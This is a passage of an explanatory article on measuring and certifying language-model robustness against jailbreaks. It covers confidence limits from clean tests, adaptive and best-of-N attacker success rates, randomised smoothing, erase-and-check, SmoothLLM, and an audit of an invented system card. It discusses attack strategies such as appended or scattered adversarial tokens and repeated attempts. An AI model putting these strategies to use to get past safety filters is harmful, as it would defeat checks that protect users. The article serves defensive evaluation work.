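1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

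To bring the chance over 1,000 tries down to 1 percent with the same confidence, the developer would need about 298,000 clean tests.

Both calculations assume that test results are independent. Test prompts often come in families, such as many requests written from one template, and prompts in a family tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34 percent. In the extreme case, the 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and all 100 prompts from the same template have the same outcome. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5 percent.

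Adaptive testing also reduces the number of trials. Kaur stresses that an attacker who makes 100 attempts and learns from each has run one trial. Thirty such campaigns therefore count as 30 trials, even though they contain 3,000 attempts, and the 9.5 percent limit applies to the success rate of a whole campaign. The developer must also fix the number of tests in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to audit a detector of AI-written text, warns that deciding when to stop based on the results so far requires a different method.

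On the attacker's side, correlation can lower the 63 percent. If one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is still 0.1 percent, but an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 1,000 times almost always fails. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model cases between these extremes by letting the success rate vary across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests that work within N tries is approximately

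1 − cN^(−α),

where c depends on α and β. With an average of 0.1 percent and α = 0.1, about 21 percent of requests work within 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

Learning can raise the attacker's chances well above 63 percent, because a success rate measured on fixed prompts may not hold for a second attempt that builds on the first. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that 63 percent remains an upper limit if the next attempt's chance of success is at most 0.1 percent after every possible history of earlier attempts, not just on average.

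They mainly study tasks with several steps, where a shared cause matters even more. If each of two steps succeeds 1 percent of the time and the steps are independent, one try at each completes the task with probability 0.01 percent. If both steps depend on the same hidden flaw, which is present 1 percent of the time, the probability is 1 percent. The attacker is also more likely to complete the task if a failed try doesn't erase earlier progress. With ten clean tests on each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can limit the chance of completing the task to 1 percent over 169 tries if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but over only 10 tries if the attacker keeps its progress.

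Developers can also forecast failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each test query would produce a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, so a developer should present the result as a forecast, not a bound.

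### How randomised smoothing certifies an image classifier

A certificate covers every input in a set, including untested ones. The best-known method for certifying large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Others had proposed it with looser guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest guarantee possible without further assumptions about the classifier.

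The method builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the original classifier would give most often if someone added random Gaussian noise to the image. To certify one image, the developer takes these steps:

1. Choose the standard deviation of the noise, σ.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and calculate a lower confidence limit, p, for the probability of that label. If p is 0.5 or less, give no certificate.
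4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. No change to the image with an overall size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's label. (If the developer also has an upper limit q for every other label's probability, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The simpler formula uses q = 1 − p.)

In the proof, the worst case is an original classifier that separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. The noisy copies move with the image when the attacker alters it, so the correct label keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary.

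Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower limit on p at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the radius is 1.15. For scale, a change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Even if all 100,000 copies had the same label, the radius would be only about 1.9, because the lower limit on p would still be below 1.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each radius, the table shows the best classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and the percentage of images it labelled correctly with a certificate.

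| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 percent by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Certification still takes a lot of compute. Each image took 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE*, a 2026 paper on estimating the radius with less compute, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

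Each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier. A developer who deploys the original classifier without the noise can't use the certificate.

### Certificates for language models

Limiting the attacker to small changes is less natural for text, because someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. The certificates available by 2026 mostly cover attacks that add or change a limited number of characters or tokens.

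*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter against text added to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to some maximum, and runs the filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a request, and the maximum is at least 20, one of the versions is the original request. The method therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter recognises the original request as harmful, and certifying this requires no tests against attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certificate covered 92 percent of 520 harmful requests, and the method let through 97 percent of safe prompts.

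The amount of computation rises quickly if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because the filter then has to check every combination of deletions. Even with a small, fast filter, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. The certificate also doesn't cover a reworded request that the filter fails to detect.

SmoothLLM applies smoothing to chatbots by making several copies of a prompt, changing random characters in each and following the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its certificate. If an attack fails on each of ten altered copies with probability 0.8, it fails on at least half of them with probability 99.4 percent. If the probability per copy is 0.4, that falls to 37 percent. The original certificate derives the probability per copy from the assumption that an attack stops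 working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with a decline estimated from known attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but it may not hold for an attack that still works after more changes than the known ones can tolerate.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a version of Llama 3 against a limited number of changed tokens. Their defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent and kept 94.1 percent of the model's usefulness on benign prompts. The 1.2 percent was measured on those attacks so, unlike the certificate, it doesn't carry over to other attacks within that limit.

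The figures are much lower for whole conversations. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026; not the Self-RedTeam group) tested six models. GPT-4o did best, with a certified 55 percent chance of staying safe for five turns and 32 percent for ten. Certifying an open model took about 2.5 hours on one A100 processor. The guarantee covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message. It also requires limits that hold in every safe state of a conversation. The researchers estimated these limits from samples, so their figures are closer to statistical estimates than to proofs.

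Some papers use the word "certified" for statistical bounds. *Lumos* (2025) bases its certified bounds on 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each of ten prompts. The median lower bound on the probability of a safe response was 57 percent for a small Llama model and 77 percent for a small Qwen model. These bounds apply to jailbreaks drawn from the sampled distribution, so they don't cover a determined attacker, who won't choose jailbreaks at random.

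### Auditing a system card

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "At equilibrium the defender is safe against any prompt", and the developer has the following evidence, all of it invented:

- The developer trained the defender against a learning attacker for 300 steps, until the success rate levelled off.
- In 3,000 tests, each with a new harmful request and a disguise drawn at random from a list of 20, human reviewers found no harmful response.
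- The developer froze the system and trained five new attackers against it for 200 GPU-hours each. On 1,000 new requests, the strongest succeeded 60 times with one attempt per request. The attacker from the original training succeeded 10 times on the same requests.
- With 100 attempts per request, the strongest attacker succeeded on 62 of 200 requests.
- The system runs erase-and-check for up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, with a filter that recognises 460 of 500 listed requests.

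The developer has to remove the words "at equilibrium" from the card, because the strongest new attacker succeeded six times as often as the one from training. The card can still describe how the developer trained the defender, since a description of the method does not guarantee a result.

"The defender" should become the full system, because the filter blocked some of the attacks and the model might do worse without it. "Is safe" should become the number of responses that reviewers labelled harmful under a published policy.

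The claim "against any prompt" has to be split up, because each test supports a different claim. The 3,000 clean tests support an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate for new requests in the 20 listed disguises. For disguises in general, the developer has at most 20 independent results. Even if the list were a random sample of all disguises, the same formula would give a limit of 14 percent. The new attackers show what a search with a known budget can achieve. Only erase-and-check supports a claim about every input in a set, and that set is small.

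The attackers' results should come first, because they are the closest to what a determined person could do. The card could then read:

> We trained version 2.1 of the model against a learning attacker and tested it with its input filter and standard settings. Human reviewers labelled the responses using our published policy. We also trained an attacker against the finished system for 200 GPU-hours. It obtained harmful responses to 6% of new requests on the first attempt (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 7.7%) and to 31% within 100 attempts. A better attacker may succeed more often. In 3,000 independent tests using 20 known disguises, we found no harmful responses. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for single attempts of this kind is below 0.1%. The filter blocks each of 460 listed requests no matter what text of up to 20 tokens someone adds to the end, but this result does not cover reworded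 requests. We did not test conversations of several turns, languages other than English, or instructions hidden in files and web pages.
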